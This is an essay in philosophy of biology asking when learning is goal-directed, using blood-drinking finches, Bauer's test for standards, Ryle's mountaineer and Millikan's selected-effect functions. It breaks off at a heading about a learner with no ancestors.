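# When is learning goal-directed? Responding to one's own success and failure, and selection across a lineage

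## Two ways behaviour can come to fit an end

An end is an outcome relative to which a behaviour or process counts as succeeding or failing, as food is for a spider mending its web. A process is goal-directed, or teleological, when its end explains it and isn't just a convenient way to describe it. Water running downhill reaches the sea, but nobody thinks it runs in order to get there. Animal behaviour is harder to classify because it can come to fit an end in two ways. An animal may change what it does after its own successes and failures. Or its ancestors may have left more descendants than rivals that behaved differently, so that only the fitting behaviour remains. Philosophers and biologists disagree about whether both routes produce genuine goal-directedness. Learning is the difficult case because natural selection produced the capacity to learn, and learning then changes behaviour within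 a single lifetime.

### The finches that drink blood

On Wolf and Darwin, the two northernmost Galápagos islands, small ground finches drink the blood of boobies, which are large seabirds. Bowman and Billeb (1965) first described the habit in *The Living Bird*, after visiting Wolf in January 1964. A finch weighing about 15 grams hops onto the wing feathers of a sitting booby, pushes its bill in near the elbow and bites the skin around the quills. It then drinks the blood that runs down them. If the booby swings its bill, the finch flies off, but it usually returns within a minute. *The gut of the finch* (2018) reports that the birds live mainly on booby blood and eggs in the dry season. *Vampire finches* (2021), an article in The Conversation by researchers who had worked on both islands, gives a lower estimate for blood, about a tenth of the diet, based on unpublished data.

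Bowman and Billeb guessed that the habit began with finches eating the black louse-flies that crawl over the boobies' white plumage, where they are easy to see. A finch stabbing at the flies might have broken the skin by accident, or got the taste for blood from flies already full of it.

That story is about the first blood-drinkers and doesn't explain how a young finch acquires the habit today. Bauer's (2007) doctoral thesis in philosophy, *Normativity without Artifice*, sets out three possibilities. The finch may inherit the habit and start pecking at wings when it reaches the right age, much as it grows its adult feathers. It may learn the habit from older birds. Or it may discover blood for itself, by going after flies, drawing blood, feeding, and doing the same again the next day. The number of blood-drinkers counted on Wolf each season could be the same in all three cases.

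Bowman and Billeb thought the habit was "probably learned" and passed between generations by tradition, but their evidence was indirect. They compared the finches with magpies and other birds that attack livestock, where removing the offending individuals seems to stop the habit spreading. But removal takes away both the birds that others might copy and those birds' genes, so the observation does not rule out inheritance. On another island, Genovesa, finches then classed as the same species lived among boobies, but Bowman and Billeb never saw them drink blood. Different genes, the lack of a local tradition or an easier dry season would each explain that.

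Experimenters have learned more about a relative, the woodpecker finch, which uses twigs and similar objects to get at hidden insects. Bandini, Motes-Rodrigo and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the mechanisms underlying the acquisition of animal tool behaviour*, describe how Sabine Tebbich's group took chicks into captivity twelve days after hatching, before they could see out of the nest. The young birds developed tool use whether or not they had watched another bird do it, so woodpecker finches do not need to copy. But, as Bandini and colleagues point out, this kind of test cannot separate an inherited predisposition from trial and error, and most likely the two interact. Mixtures can also occur within one species. New Caledonian crows raised without models to copy take up simple stick tools, but do not make some of the elaborate tools that wild crows make.

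To tell whether a behaviour is inherited or learned by trial and error, an experimenter would have to change what the behaviour brings. For example, the experimenter could give young finches a dummy booby that never bleeds. A finch that had learned to peck boobies from the results should peck less or try somewhere else. This is individual-level correction, in which an individual changes after its own failure. A finch with a fixed inherited habit would go on pecking. If all boobies stopped bleeding, finches with the inherited habit would waste time and leave fewer young, and after enough generations the habit would fade. In this lineage-level correction (a lineage is a line of ancestors and descendants), the population changes because failing variants leave fewer descendants, even if no individual changes.

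Copying fits neither description neatly, partly because the word covers several things. Bandini and Tennie (2020), in *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use*, distinguish imitation, in which one animal copies the form of another's behaviour, from local enhancement, in which the presence of others only draws an animal to a place. Bowman and Billeb noticed something like the latter on Wolf, where a finch on a booby's back, or a red smear on a white wing, seemed to attract more finches. Each newcomer might then work out the biting for itself, so what looks like a tradition could be many separate discoveries made in the same spot because other birds were there. Other social learning does not depend on results at all. Norway rats come to prefer a food whose traces they find on another rat's body, and Bauer cites experiments in which this happened even when the other rat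 was dead.

### Learning and natural selection

Learning, in the broad sense psychologists use, is a lasting change in an individual's behaviour or dispositions caused by experience. Changes caused by growth or injury do not count as learning. Much learning depends on feedback, in which the result of a process influences how the process continues. A thermostat has feedback but does not learn, because its rule for switching the heating never changes.

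In operant learning, the consequences of an act change how often the animal repeats it. A rat that gets a food pellet whenever it presses a lever comes to press more often, and if the pellets stop, it presses less. In Pavlovian learning, the animal learns that one event predicts another, regardless of what the animal does. A dog that hears a bell before every meal begins to salivate at the bell, although the meal would come whether it salivated or not. The rat's lever presses succeed or fail at getting food, but when the bell rings and no food follows, only the dog's prediction has failed. Any view that bases goal-directedness on the success and failure of acts is therefore easier to apply to the rat than to the dog.

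Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that offspring tend to resemble their parents in the respects that vary, and that some variants leave more offspring than others because of the difference. The finches' beaks are a likely case. On Wolf and Darwin they are longer and more pointed than in populations that do not drink blood, and the researchers writing in The Conversation attribute this to selection. They also write that the finches "learned" to pierce the skin at the base of young feathers. Both may well be true, since even if each bird has to discover the habit for itself, selection can, over thousands of years, favour the birds whose beaks let them benefit from it.

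### What heritability measures

It is tempting to think that genetics could settle the matter, and that if blood-drinking turned out to be highly heritable, the finches could not be learning it. This misreads the word. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is due to inherited differences. In symbols it is V<sub>G</sub> / V<sub>P</sub>, the variance that comes from inherited differences divided by the total variance. (Breeders often use a narrower version, which counts only some of the inherited part.)

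An invented population of birds has two inherited variants, A and B. Each variant lives on both poor and rich ground, and the four groups are equal in size. The entries are blood meals per week.

| | Poor ground | Rich ground |
|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 10 | 12 |
| Variant B | 14 | 16 |

The mean is 13. The four groups lie 3, 1, 1 and 3 away from it, so the total variance, which is the average of the squared distances, is 5. Variant A averages 11 and variant B averages 15, each 2 away from the mean, so inherited differences contribute a variance of 4. The ground contributes the remaining 1, and heritability is therefore 4/5, or 80 per cent.

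If every bird moves to rich ground, the only scores left are 12 and 16. All the variation is then inherited, so heritability rises to 100 per cent. If both kinds of ground remain but only variant A breeds, the scores are 10 and 12, and heritability drops to zero. Neither change affects how any single finch comes to drink blood.

The original 80 per cent is just as uninformative about mechanism. Birds with variant B might have a stronger inborn urge to peck at wings, which no amount of failure would weaken. Or they might have longer beaks, so that each attempt yields more blood and they learn from the results to make more attempts. Both cases would produce the same table, so heritability can be high even if every finch learns from its own successes and failures. It can also be zero when no finch learns this way, for example if all of them had the same rigid habit and differed only because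 some had been better fed as chicks. If every bird scored exactly the same, there would be no variance to divide up and heritability would be undefined.

### Having a function and acting for an end

Everyday talk of purpose does not separate functions from goals, but the finch case shows that they differ. A heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping sound or take up room in the chest, though it does those things too. A heart too diseased to pump still has that function, which is why doctors can call it a failing heart. Yet nobody supposes that the heart is trying to pump. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, illustrates the distinction by noting that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

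A contrasting case is Bauer's example of a bear that wants the grubs inside a log. The bear rolls the log over, but the log stays whole. It then tears at the log, which shatters and exposes the grubs. The failure of rolling partly explains why the bear went on to tear, and the success of tearing partly explains why it will tear at the next log. The bear is acting for an end. Its movements may also have functions, but the bear itself acts and changes its approach.

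An animal's behaviour can have a function that differs from its goal. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Wright observed that experiments with artificial light could show that the plankton are seeking a fairly constant level of light. The light itself probably does them little good. Okasha suggests that selection more likely favoured the movement for a benefit that accompanies the light level, such as avoiding predators. Wright had thought the benefit was oxygen. If it is avoiding predators, then the movement's goal is to stay at a certain light level, and its function is to keep the plankton away from predators.

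Similarly, selection could have given blood-drinking in finches the function of feeding the bird even if no finch has ever adjusted its pecking in response to what it got. Conversely, a finch that discovered blood-drinking last week may be biting in order to feed, even if selection has never acted on the behaviour. Showing that a behaviour has a function, in the sense that selection favoured it for some effect, therefore does not show that the animal is acting for that effect.

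### Why it matters whether standards of success are real

The dispute reaches well beyond zoology because error seems to require a standard. In Bauer's example, a male alligator's water dance is for courtship even when no female responds, and saying that the dance failed assumes it was supposed to achieve something. Beliefs can also be false and perceptions can mislead, whereas a stone rolling down a hill cannot get anything wrong. Agency needs a standard too, since an action can miss its aim. Anyone who hopes to explain minds as part of the physical world therefore has to find standards of success that no mind has set. If every standard came from a mind, and having a mind meant already being subject to standards, the explanation would be circular. William James doubted that nature contains such standards. In a passage from 1890 that Bauer quotes, he wrote that survival enters physiology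 only as "an hypothesis made by an onlooker about the future", and that the organs themselves are indifferent to whether the animal lives. On that view, if a fixed pecking habit starves a finch, the habit has not failed at anything unless the finch or someone watching minds the result.

Philosophers who think that some ends are real have given four accounts of what it takes to have one. For Bauer, it takes sensitivity to success and failure. A system is sensitive in this sense when an act's success or failure in achieving the end shifts the system's later behaviour towards that end. Others hold that learning has an end because what it did for earlier learners helped them leave more descendants. A third group finds ends in how a system is organised now, wherever feedback brings it back on course after a disturbance or its own activity keeps it in existence. On the most demanding view, only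 creatures that represent the outcome they seek, and act because of that representation, are goal-directed.

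## The view that responding to one's own success and failure is what counts

Bauer mainly credits the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle with the idea that behaviour is goal-directed when its own success and failure affect it. He finds much the same idea in William James.

### Romeo and the mountaineer

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James contrasts iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against it forever and never go round the edge. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs over it or finds another way. James draws the same contrast between air bubbles and a frog, both rising through water beneath an upturned jar. The bubbles lodge under the glass, while the frog explores, swims down again and gets out under the rim. Romeo has a fixed end and can change his path to reach it, whereas the filings follow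 a fixed path and arrive only if luck allows.

James wanted a test for the presence of mind. He thought that an idea of the end helps to steer an intelligent agent, and in that respect he is closer to those who require a represented goal. He also warned that usefulness proves little, because digestion and plant growth are useful and most people attribute them to automatic mechanism. Bauer's side can still borrow his experiment of putting an obstacle in the way and watching whether the behaviour changes.

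In that example, though, Romeo may go round the wall simply because he sees it. He would then be responding to an obstacle rather than to a failure, and he need not behave any differently tomorrow. Ryle's mountaineer, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), does respond to his own success and failure. As he crosses icy rocks in the dark in a high wind, he tends not to repeat a step that goes wrong, and he keeps and improves on a new trick that works, so he is teaching himself to walk as he walks. Someone strolling along a pavement out of habit is not learning in this way. Ryle wrote that in mere habit "one performance is a replica of its predecessors", whereas in skilled conduct earlier performances modify later ones. He also held that skill takes more than performing correctly. A good clock keeps time and a well-drilled circus seal does its tricks without a fault, but they only satisfy a standard,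 while a skilled person applies one and is ready to notice and correct lapses.

Ryle was distinguishing intelligence from habit, but Bauer reads him as distinguishing the purposive from the automatic, and extends the point to creatures that may have no thoughts at all. His evidence is what scientists and philosophers say when they deny that a behaviour has a purpose. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll denied that night moths act towards a goal when they flee from bats, since they flee just the same from a squeaking glass stopper. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth doubted that birds of the chickadee family foresee the use of the food they store, since some birds in her laboratory went on indefinitely putting peanuts where they dropped out of reach. The philosopher Fred Dretske denied that a plant changes colour in order to attract pollinators, since it would change whether or not any came. In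 each case, the objection is that failure does not change the behaviour. Bauer then imagines a moth that, after several harmless squeaks, stops fleeing from stoppers but still flees from bats. Most people would be willing to say that this moth flees in order to escape predators.

Bauer also argues that both rival views are attractive because they offer ways of being sensitive to success and failure. A represented goal seems important because a creature that can compare its goal with its results can adjust. A representation that controlled nothing, like a daydream about winning the lottery, would not help. A history of selection seems important because a lineage appears to drop whatever fails. But this is evidence about how people use the word "purpose", as Bauer admits when he calls the exercise anthropology. It leaves open whether there is anything outside minds for a moth or a shrimp to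 fail at. To show that there is, he needs a way to recognise a standard in nature.

### Bauer's test

A standard in this sense can hold even when most cases fail to meet it, so it differs from an average. Most drivers on a road may exceed the speed limit, and they are still breaking it. A standard also differs from a report in that, when it conflicts with what happens, what happens is open to correction rather than the statement. The same sentence can state either one. "Only the goalkeeper handles the ball" could be a report of what happens in football or one of its rules. If a defender handles the ball, the report is wrong and the speaker ought to withdraw it, but the rule still holds and the defender is at fault.

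Correction does not need anyone who intends it. In Bauer's example a man called Larry pulls up every daffodil that grows out of line. Larry may never have noticed that he does this, and he might be surprised to hear it. All the same, his weeding holds the daffodils to a standard. From cases like this Bauer builds a test, which comes to five conditions:

1. There is a pattern, though it may have many exceptions.
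2. Exceptions to it are possible.
3. Something modifies or eliminates exceptions, or would do so if any arose.
4. It acts on them because they are exceptions.
5. This is part of the reason why the pattern is stable.

The words "or would do so" allow for a standard even where nothing has ever needed correcting. At a press conference where every journalist is wearing a pass, the guard at the door has never had to challenge anyone, but the guard's readiness to do so still helps to explain why the pattern will last. If the journalists all had their passes tattooed on their foreheads, no exception could occur and the guard would be irrelevant. The same words also let the view avoid an awkward consequence of Ryle's contrast. A person strolling along a pavement can be walking in order to get home, even if today's steps copy yesterday's, provided that a stumble would change how they walk.

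Bauer uses three look-alike cases to show what the conditions exclude. In the first, cars normally last twenty years, but heavy rain in Seattle rusts them away before they reach ten. The rain keeps the city's cars young, but it falls on new and old cars alike, so it is not correcting the old ones. Bauer then supposes that a factory coating protects each car for its first ten years, so the rain damages only older cars. He still finds no standard, since a car's age is not why the rain falls on it.

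The second is an ant that turns ninety degrees whenever it sets out to forage. On the few occasions when it fails to turn, something different puts it back on course each time: a gust of wind, a slip on the sand, a fallen leaf. Each correction has its own cause, but nothing corrects exceptions in general, and the pattern has held so far by luck.

The third case is a man who lays his coat over puddles so that women can cross. People would once have criticised him for not doing it. Nobody would now, so the old custom explains his habit but no longer sets a standard for it. This is a problem for the view that past correction is enough by itself.

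A benefit is not enough to give something a purpose either. A squirrel that has lost part of its tail to a hawk may be able to slip past the device guarding a bird feeder. Its short tail is useful, but Bauer says it would serve a purpose only if the squirrel acted to keep it short, for instance by gnawing it back as it regrew.

A thing can be subject to a standard, as a heart is, without acting in order to meet it. Suppose villagers eat the mushrooms in a nearby field and keep fertiliser ready in case the crop fails. The field is then for feeding the villagers, but the mushrooms are not trying to feed anybody.

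### The shrimp that always grooms

Caridean shrimp, a group of more than 2,800 species, smell with a pair of small antennae called antennules, whose fine hairs take in dissolved chemicals. Silt and waste settle on these hairs, and microscopic algae grow so thickly on them that their weight can snap the hairs off within two weeks. Most shrimp keep their antennules working by repeatedly drawing them through the bristles of a leg-like limb, which scrapes them clean.

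A shrimp in clean water, with nothing to scrape off, goes on grooming as before, even though the grooming looks like a response to dirt. Some observational evidence also suggests that extra dirt does not make it groom more. The grooming is not a correction, because failing antennules do not prompt it. Bauer concludes that the individual shrimp is insensitive to whether its antennules succeed or fail.

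He is uneasy about stopping there and imagines how the species might change. If the water became dirty only now and then, shrimp might evolve a sensor that started the grooming when less water flowed through the hairs. Later, a new alga that did not block the flow might make the sensor useless, and selection would restore constant grooming. The antennules did the same job throughout, and at every stage that job explains why the shrimp groomed as they did. But if purpose depended on the sensor, the antennules would be for smelling only in the middle period.

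Bauer's solution is to look at the clade, the whole branch of related shrimp. Shrimp with a poor sense of smell find less food and, in some species, fewer mates. Their lines tend to die out, which helps keep good antennules common. Bauer thinks the pattern passes the test at that level. The antennules are for receiving chemicals because selection works against poor ones, though no shrimp acts in order to receive chemicals.

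The same account applies to traits that animals copy from each other. A colony of rats might eat thistle seeds because their companions do, but sometimes take the seeds of a similar plant by mistake. If those seeds are just as nourishing, the mistake does no harm, and there is no standard of eating thistle in particular. If they are mildly poisonous, rats that eat them leave fewer young, and Bauer says that the foraging is then for thistle seeds, even if no rat has learned anything from being ill.

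### Learning towards an end not yet reached

The test fits beginners poorly because it starts from a pattern and its exceptions. A child learning to walk has not yet walked, so every attempt so far is an exception and there is no pattern to return to. Adults who can walk provide a pattern only if the child is copying them. Likewise, adult finches that drink blood don't provide a pattern for a finch that discovers blood for itself. Bauer uses the word "ideal" for a standard that nothing has yet met. Someone practising a slap shot in ice hockey can picture a good one, but it is implausible that a finch pictures drinking blood before it has done so.

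Bauer uses a story about wheelbarrows to show how an ideal could operate without being in anyone's mind. Over several centuries, an isolated village produces eighteen designs, three of which become common, one after another. Nobody compares them. Each villager builds at most one barrow at a time, copying a parent's, and new designs come from copying mistakes. But a barrow that carries more for less effort brings in more of the harvest, so the families that own one do better and hand the design on. As long as the first design is the best available, worse ones become less common. When a copying mistake produces a better design, the first becomes the exception. The same ideal, the greatest load for the least effort, explains both the first design's long success and its replacement.

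For an individual learner, Bauer replaces the barrows with acts, in a deliberate parallel with natural selection. He borrows the term "differential amplification" from the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman. The amplification of an act is roughly the probability that the animal will do it again. A bear facing a log can roll it or tear at it on a given occasion, so the two acts compete for the same opportunities. The bear also repeats each act imperfectly, and occasionally a new variant appears. If tearing has the higher amplification, it displaces rolling, and a better way of tearing may later displace the first. The bear gets better at opening logs without representing the skill it is acquiring.

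The problem is that amplification is a matter of repetition, so if greater amplification made an act better, every habit that took hold would be an improvement, including nail-biting. Bauer does require the act to contribute something to the animal's life, but an act can be repeated more often without contributing anything. A finch might peck more and more at red paint because red excites it, and never get any blood. So success needs a definition that does not mention repetition, and we then need evidence to tell whether success affects repetition at all.

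### A simple measure

The following measure is offered only to make the idea easier to handle, and is not Bauer's. Fix an act and an end, and compare

S = P(repeat | success) − P(repeat | failure)

with the cues the same in both cases, including how hungry the animal is. The first term is the chance that the animal repeats the act when the last attempt achieved the end, and the second is the chance that it does so when the last attempt failed. If S is zero, the outcome made no difference.

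Holding the cues fixed is essential. Suppose a finch pecks at 90 per cent of wings with a red smear and 40 per cent of clean ones, whatever happened last time. Only successful pecks leave a smear.

| What the finch sees next time | Repeats after success | Repeats after failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smear after success, clean wing after failure | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Clean wing in both cases | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
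| Smear in both cases | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The bird only responds to red, but someone watching in the field would see the first row and might conclude that it learns from its results. A bird that pecked at clean wings 70 per cent of the time after getting blood and 30 per cent after a dry peck would have an S of 0.4. An experimenter should also choose at random which pecks yield blood, because a stronger bird might succeed more often and also peck more often.

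James's filings score zero, and so does Romeo if he goes round whenever he sees a wall. But if he finds a gate locked one evening and doesn't try it the next, although it looks exactly the same, his failure has changed what he does and his score is positive. On the available evidence, the shrimp's grooming scores about zero.

The measure can give a negative score to an animal that is responding as its end requires. A bird that has just emptied a flower of nectar does well to go elsewhere, so its score for revisiting that flower would be negative. To avoid this, one would have to score how the bird chooses flowers, not the single visit. A positive score also doesn't identify the end. A finch that pecks more after getting blood might be after food, salt or water, and finding out which would take an experiment that supplied them separately.

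### "Because it is an exception"

Bauer's test depends mostly on its fourth condition, which has at least two readings. On the strict reading, whatever does the correcting must single out the exceptions, as Larry does and rain does not. This excludes the coated cars, but it seems to exclude the shrimp as well, because dirt settles on good and bad antennules alike. Bauer sees this problem and answers that the presence of rivals with a better sense of smell, not dirt, eliminates the poor smellers, since a population made up entirely of poor smellers would probably survive.

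The answer doesn't work, because competition affects every shrimp, just as rain falls on every car. Competition harms shrimp with a poor sense of smell more because they are worse at finding food, just as rain harms old cars more because they have lost their coating. The strict reading could even exclude ordinary learning. If a brain adjusts itself after every act, and only the direction of the adjustment depends on the result, then the brain doesn't single out failures either.

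On a looser reading, we change only whether something is an exception and see whether its fate changes. This gives a better reason for excluding the cars, because their fate depends on their coating and not their age. A five-year-old car rusts if its coating is stripped, while an old car with a fresh coat survives. The shrimp pass the test, because smelling badly harms a shrimp's prospects. But the stones in a river also pass. If the current grinds soft stones away, their softness destroys them, and their destruction keeps the bed hard. This is a problem for the looser reading, because hardly anyone would say that the river bed has hard stones as its end.

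Bauer later became more willing to accept results of this kind. In *Normative Characterization in Biological and Cognitive Explanations*, Bauer (2015) restates the idea in terms of "counteractive constraints". A system under such a constraint can leave a certain state, but something then tends to send it back, as sweating brings down a high body temperature. A barrier that only prevents departure does not count, because nothing sends back a system that gets past it. He allows that some non-living systems meet the condition. He suggests that physicists rarely speak of right and wrong states because stability is not as central to their work as it is to biology. He also separates standards from functions, so a standard of dress or a local accent can exist without having a purpose.

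The position is consistent, but it requires very little for something to count as a standard. On this account, a flatworm in the light is in the wrong state because its light-sensing cells will move it under cover. The risk of being eaten is irrelevant, and if the cells stopped working, staying in the light would no longer be wrong. Bauer accepts that this sounds strange, but replies that nature contains no general standard of survival and that "bad for the worm" only means that the worm is less likely to live.

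A bigger difficulty for an account of learning is that the flatworm might correct its state without changing what it does next time. It could crawl back under cover a thousand times in exactly the same way. Anyone who wants to use sensitivity to identify goal-directed learning has to add Ryle's condition that earlier performances modify later ones. This condition excludes the river stones, the flatworm and thermostats, but keeps the mountaineer and the bear.

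### What happens to the contrast with selection

Bauer thinks selection can produce real ends, as individual correction does, although his name for his condition suggests that selection produces only the appearance of them. He writes that if selection enlarged the fennec fox's ears, which help it to lose heat in the desert, the clade would be "genuinely learning" to improve them. On this view, the two routes to fitting behaviour differ in whether the animal or the lineage is sensitive.

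He tries to distinguish them by saying that the shrimp's antennules have a purpose although nothing acts for that purpose. This fits badly with his earlier argument, from Ryle, that sensitivity is enough for acting purposively. He now says that the clade is sensitive, so it should follow that the clade acts purposively, yet he says there is no need to think so.

Bauer's treatment of the foxes also excludes many cases of selection. On his account, the clade is sensitive only if foxes with better ears reduce the number of foxes with worse ones. If both kinds multiply freely but those with better ears multiply faster, he calls the change genetic drift and finds no standard. Biologists normally use "drift" for changes due to chance, and would count a steady difference in reproduction caused by ears as selection.

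A defender of the view could instead give up lineage-level standards by deleting "or eliminates" from the third condition. The bear that tears at the log is the same bear that had tried rolling it without success, whereas the shrimp that replace a poor smeller may never have failed at anything. This narrower version better explains what is distinctive about learning, but another theory is needed to explain the purpose of the antennules.

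Whether a process modifies what failed or eliminates it also depends on what one counts. The bear does not modify its failed act of rolling but drops it and does something else. Learning therefore also works by elimination if we count acts, and selection works by modification if we count lineages. So the narrower version needs a reason to treat the bear, but not the lineage, as the thing that fails and changes. The most obvious reason is physical. The failure alters the bear's nervous system, and the bear carries that change to the next log. When a shrimp starves, its death need not leave any trace in the surviving shrimp.

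## The view that a history of selection gives learning its end

To explain what a shrimp's antennules are for, Bauer had to treat the whole clade as the thing that corrects failures. The selected-effect account doesn't require anything to be correcting bad antennules now. On this account, a thing is for whatever its predecessors did that led selection to favour them. Antennules are for smelling because smelling well helped earlier shrimp leave descendants.

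### Functions as selected effects

The account grew out of a 1973 article by Larry Wright, who proposed that we say what a trait is for by saying why it is there. On this view, hearts are for pumping because pumping is why they are there. But a heart has to exist before it can pump anything, which makes the explanation seem backwards. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, raises the same puzzle about zebras: if stripes deter biting flies, how can that explain why zebras have stripes? The stripes that explain this belonged to earlier zebras. Those stripes kept flies away, so their owners left more young, and the young had stripes too.

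Wright himself refused to treat "because X does Z" as shorthand for what things like X did in the past, as Millikan (1989) points out in *In Defense of Proper Functions*. She denies that her analysis overlaps with his at all. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, nevertheless sees much of the later work as refining Wright's idea, though he adds that several of the writers involved resist that description.

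Millikan's own definition has two parts. Roughly, an item has the function of doing F if it meets one of these conditions:

1. It is a copy of earlier items that did F, partly because of the features it has copied from them, and it exists because they did F.
2. It is the product of something that had the function of doing F, and that normally does F by producing items like this one.

Organs and instincts have their functions because they are copied from earlier ones. The condition about producers covers things that have no ancestors of their own kind, and it is the one that matters for learning. Karen Neander's version stays closer to genetics. In her definition, as quoted by Buller, a trait's function is whatever traits of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes and so caused selection to favour the genes behind the trait. Both versions assume that past selection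 helps explain why a present heart or stripe exists. Elliott Sober's argument that selection explains only facts about populations would put that assumption in doubt.

Millikan's main argument for defining a thing's function by its history is that things can fail to perform their functions. Like the failing heart, a can opener so badly made that it never opens a can still has its function. If a thing's function had to be something it does or could do, these things would have no function to fail at. Function also can't be defined as what most things of the kind succeed in doing, because most mating displays may attract no mate. Nor is resembling things that succeed enough to give a thing their function, since a piece of driftwood shaped like an oar is not a defective oar.

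One could reply that a mouse's behaviour is for escaping cats if the mouse would escape them under normal conditions. Millikan asks what makes conditions normal, since a mouse will not run from a cat while under water or just after swallowing cyanide. If "normal" means average, then throwing all the other mice into outer space would make outer space normal for the one left behind, and its main disposition under normal conditions would be to explode. If "normal" means ideal, normal conditions would include no cats. She concludes that normal conditions have to be something like those in which earlier mice's dispositions helped them to survive. The same question arises for Bauer's test, which depends on what would correct an exception if one arose, because a guard who would stop an intruder while awake would not do so while asleep.

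Millikan means her definition to cover purpose as well as function. In her view, the right history is enough to make behaviour purposive, and feedback and flexibility are only signs of such a history. The shrimp would then be grooming for a purpose, however rigidly it grooms. This merges the function of a behaviour with the goal of the animal, which Okasha keeps separate. A learning animal, though, has both flexibility and the right history, because it adjusts to its results and its capacity to adjust has evolved. The dispute is about which of the two determines what counts as success.

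### How a new behaviour gets a function

A rat that learns to press a lever for food does something its ancestors never did. If functions come from what predecessors did, lever-pressing seems to have no function, and neither does anything else that an animal is the first to learn. Millikan answers this problem with what she calls relational functions, which Roloff explains in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* using Millikan's example of the chameleon.

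The mechanism that rearranges the pigments in a chameleon's skin has a relational function, which is to match the colour of whatever the chameleon is sitting on, not to produce any particular colour. If a chameleon sits on something of a colour that no chameleon has ever met, the mechanism is supposed to produce that colour, although no ancestor ever did. History fixes a rule f, the present surroundings supply a value b, and the mechanism ought to produce f(b), even if f(b) has never occurred before. Likewise, a calculator has a right answer to give when someone enters a sum that nobody has entered before.

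The new colour also has a function of its own, which is to hide the chameleon from predators. It gets this function from the mechanism that made it, so Millikan calls the function derived. A product doesn't take over everything its producer is for. Roloff explains that it takes over only what the producer achieves by making the product. (Real chameleons may change colour partly or mainly to signal to each other, as Roloff notes, but the example works the same way if matching is only supposed.)

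Millikan's other example is the honeybee's waggle dance, which directs other bees to nectar. The table lists both examples alongside a rat that learns to press a lever.

| | Chameleon | Honeybee | Rat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule fixed by selection | Match the background | Dance in a way that corresponds to where the nectar is | Repeat what brings reward |
| Supplied by the present | This background | This patch of flowers | A lever that yields food |
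| New product | A colour | A particular dance | Pressing the lever |
| Derived function of the product | Hiding the chameleon | Sending bees to that patch | Getting food |

On this view, a finch that learned to drink blood last week already has a habit with a function. Selection need not have acted on blood-drinking itself, only on the capacity to repeat what feeds the bird. But there has to be an evolved mechanism behind the behaviour. If a finch first drew blood by accident while stabbing at a fly, that stab did not yet have the function of drawing blood.

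### Two sick mice

So far the account has only allowed for learned behaviour. The main reason to think that learning needs an evolved function is that learning can go wrong. Artiga (2010), in *Learning and Selection Processes*, uses the example of two mice to present an argument by Carolyn Price. Frederick falls ill after eating a poisonous aconite leaf, and from then on avoids anything that smells of aconite. Natasha falls ill after eating blackberries and from then on avoids them, although they are the most nourishing fruit in her diet and made her ill only because acid rain had fallen on them that morning.

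Natasha seems to have learned the wrong thing and Frederick the right one. Yet they learned in the same way, since each ate something, suffered for it and stopped eating it. If the learning process alone determined what a mouse was supposed to do afterwards, both would have learned correctly. Price infers that the standard must come from what the learning mechanism evolved to do.

Many species form aversions of this kind, usually after a single bad meal, and a rat's aversion follows smell and taste but not colour, shape or place. Artiga therefore suggests that the mechanism has something like this rule as its relational function: if eating a thing makes you sick, do not eat what smells like it. Selection favoured the rule because it usually kept animals from eating poison, so the mechanism also has the more distant function of avoiding poisonous food. Frederick's aversion fulfils both functions.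 Natasha's is a case of mislearning because it follows the rule but does not help her avoid poisonous food.

More precisely, the distant function is to avoid poison while still eating what is good for the mouse, since a mouse that ate nothing would also avoid poison. Natasha's aversion will not lead her to eat poison, but she fails to do both things together. Her learning mechanism is not broken, however. Roloff distinguishes a broken coffee machine from a working one with no coffee in it, and Natasha's mechanism is like the second machine, because it is intact but the rain has deprived it of the conditions it needs.

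The aversion could even be wrong most of the time and keep its function. Let p be the chance that a food which has just made a mouse ill really is poisonous, L the cost of eating the poison again, and C the cost of giving up a good food. Avoiding the food pays on average when

pL > (1 − p)C.

If L is 100 and C is 5, avoidance is beneficial on average whenever p is more than about 5 per cent. With p at 10 per cent, nine out of ten aversions would be mistakes like Natasha's, but selection could still favour the mechanism that produced them. The numbers are invented, but they show why a selected-effect theorist does not identify a function with what usually happens.

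The two mice are a problem for the view that sensitivity to success and failure is enough. Both are sensitive, since both changed what they did after a meal went badly. Bauer could answer that Natasha's end is nourishing food and that her aversion now keeps her from it. But he would have to say what makes nourishing food her end. Her later corrections can't do so, because she never touches blackberries again and so never gets the feedback that would show her aversion to be a mistake.

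Price's conclusion still does not follow from the example alone. The example shows that something besides the episode of learning makes Natasha's aversion a mistake. That could be an evolved function, but it could also be the fact that she is now worse fed, which would be true whatever her ancestors had done.

Artiga accepts that evolved functions explain the mice, but denies that they explain all the standards that apply to learned behaviour. His counterexample is Eric, a rat in a box where pressing a lever yields food when a light is on. Eric presses by chance, gets food, and gradually learns to press when the light is on. Selection gave rats no rule about lights and levers. The only evolved rule that covers the case is "do whatever gets reinforced", and Artiga argues that this amounts to "acquire a new function". Pressing is what Eric is supposed to do because it has brought him food.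 Mislearning is still possible, because the learning mechanism has the distant function of increasing the animal's fitness (roughly, its success in surviving and reproducing), and a rewarded habit can fail to increase fitness.

This answer depends on treating reinforcement as a kind of selection, and *Learning and selection* (Kingsbury 2008) rejects that step as a basis for the functions of beliefs. It also isn't clear that Eric's case requires this step. The chameleon's new colour has a function without any selection among colours during that chameleon's lifetime, and lever-pressing could get its function in the same way. Artiga shows that a learned act could get a function from two sources, but doesn't show that it needs both.

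Drug habits are a case where the two sources might conflict. Dopamine is a chemical that normally helps to reinforce rewarded behaviour, but alcohol, nicotine and amphetamines raise it whether or not there has been a reward. Justin Garson and David Papineau argue that the resulting habit has the function of getting the drug, and that no evolved function covers it. Roloff replies that a product can have a derived function even if its producer worked in abnormal conditions, just as a malformed heart is still a heart. If Roloff is right, we can class the habit with Natasha's aversion. Reinforced habits are supposed to bring the benefits that such habits brought to ancestors, and the drug habit doesn't.

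### A learner with no ancestors

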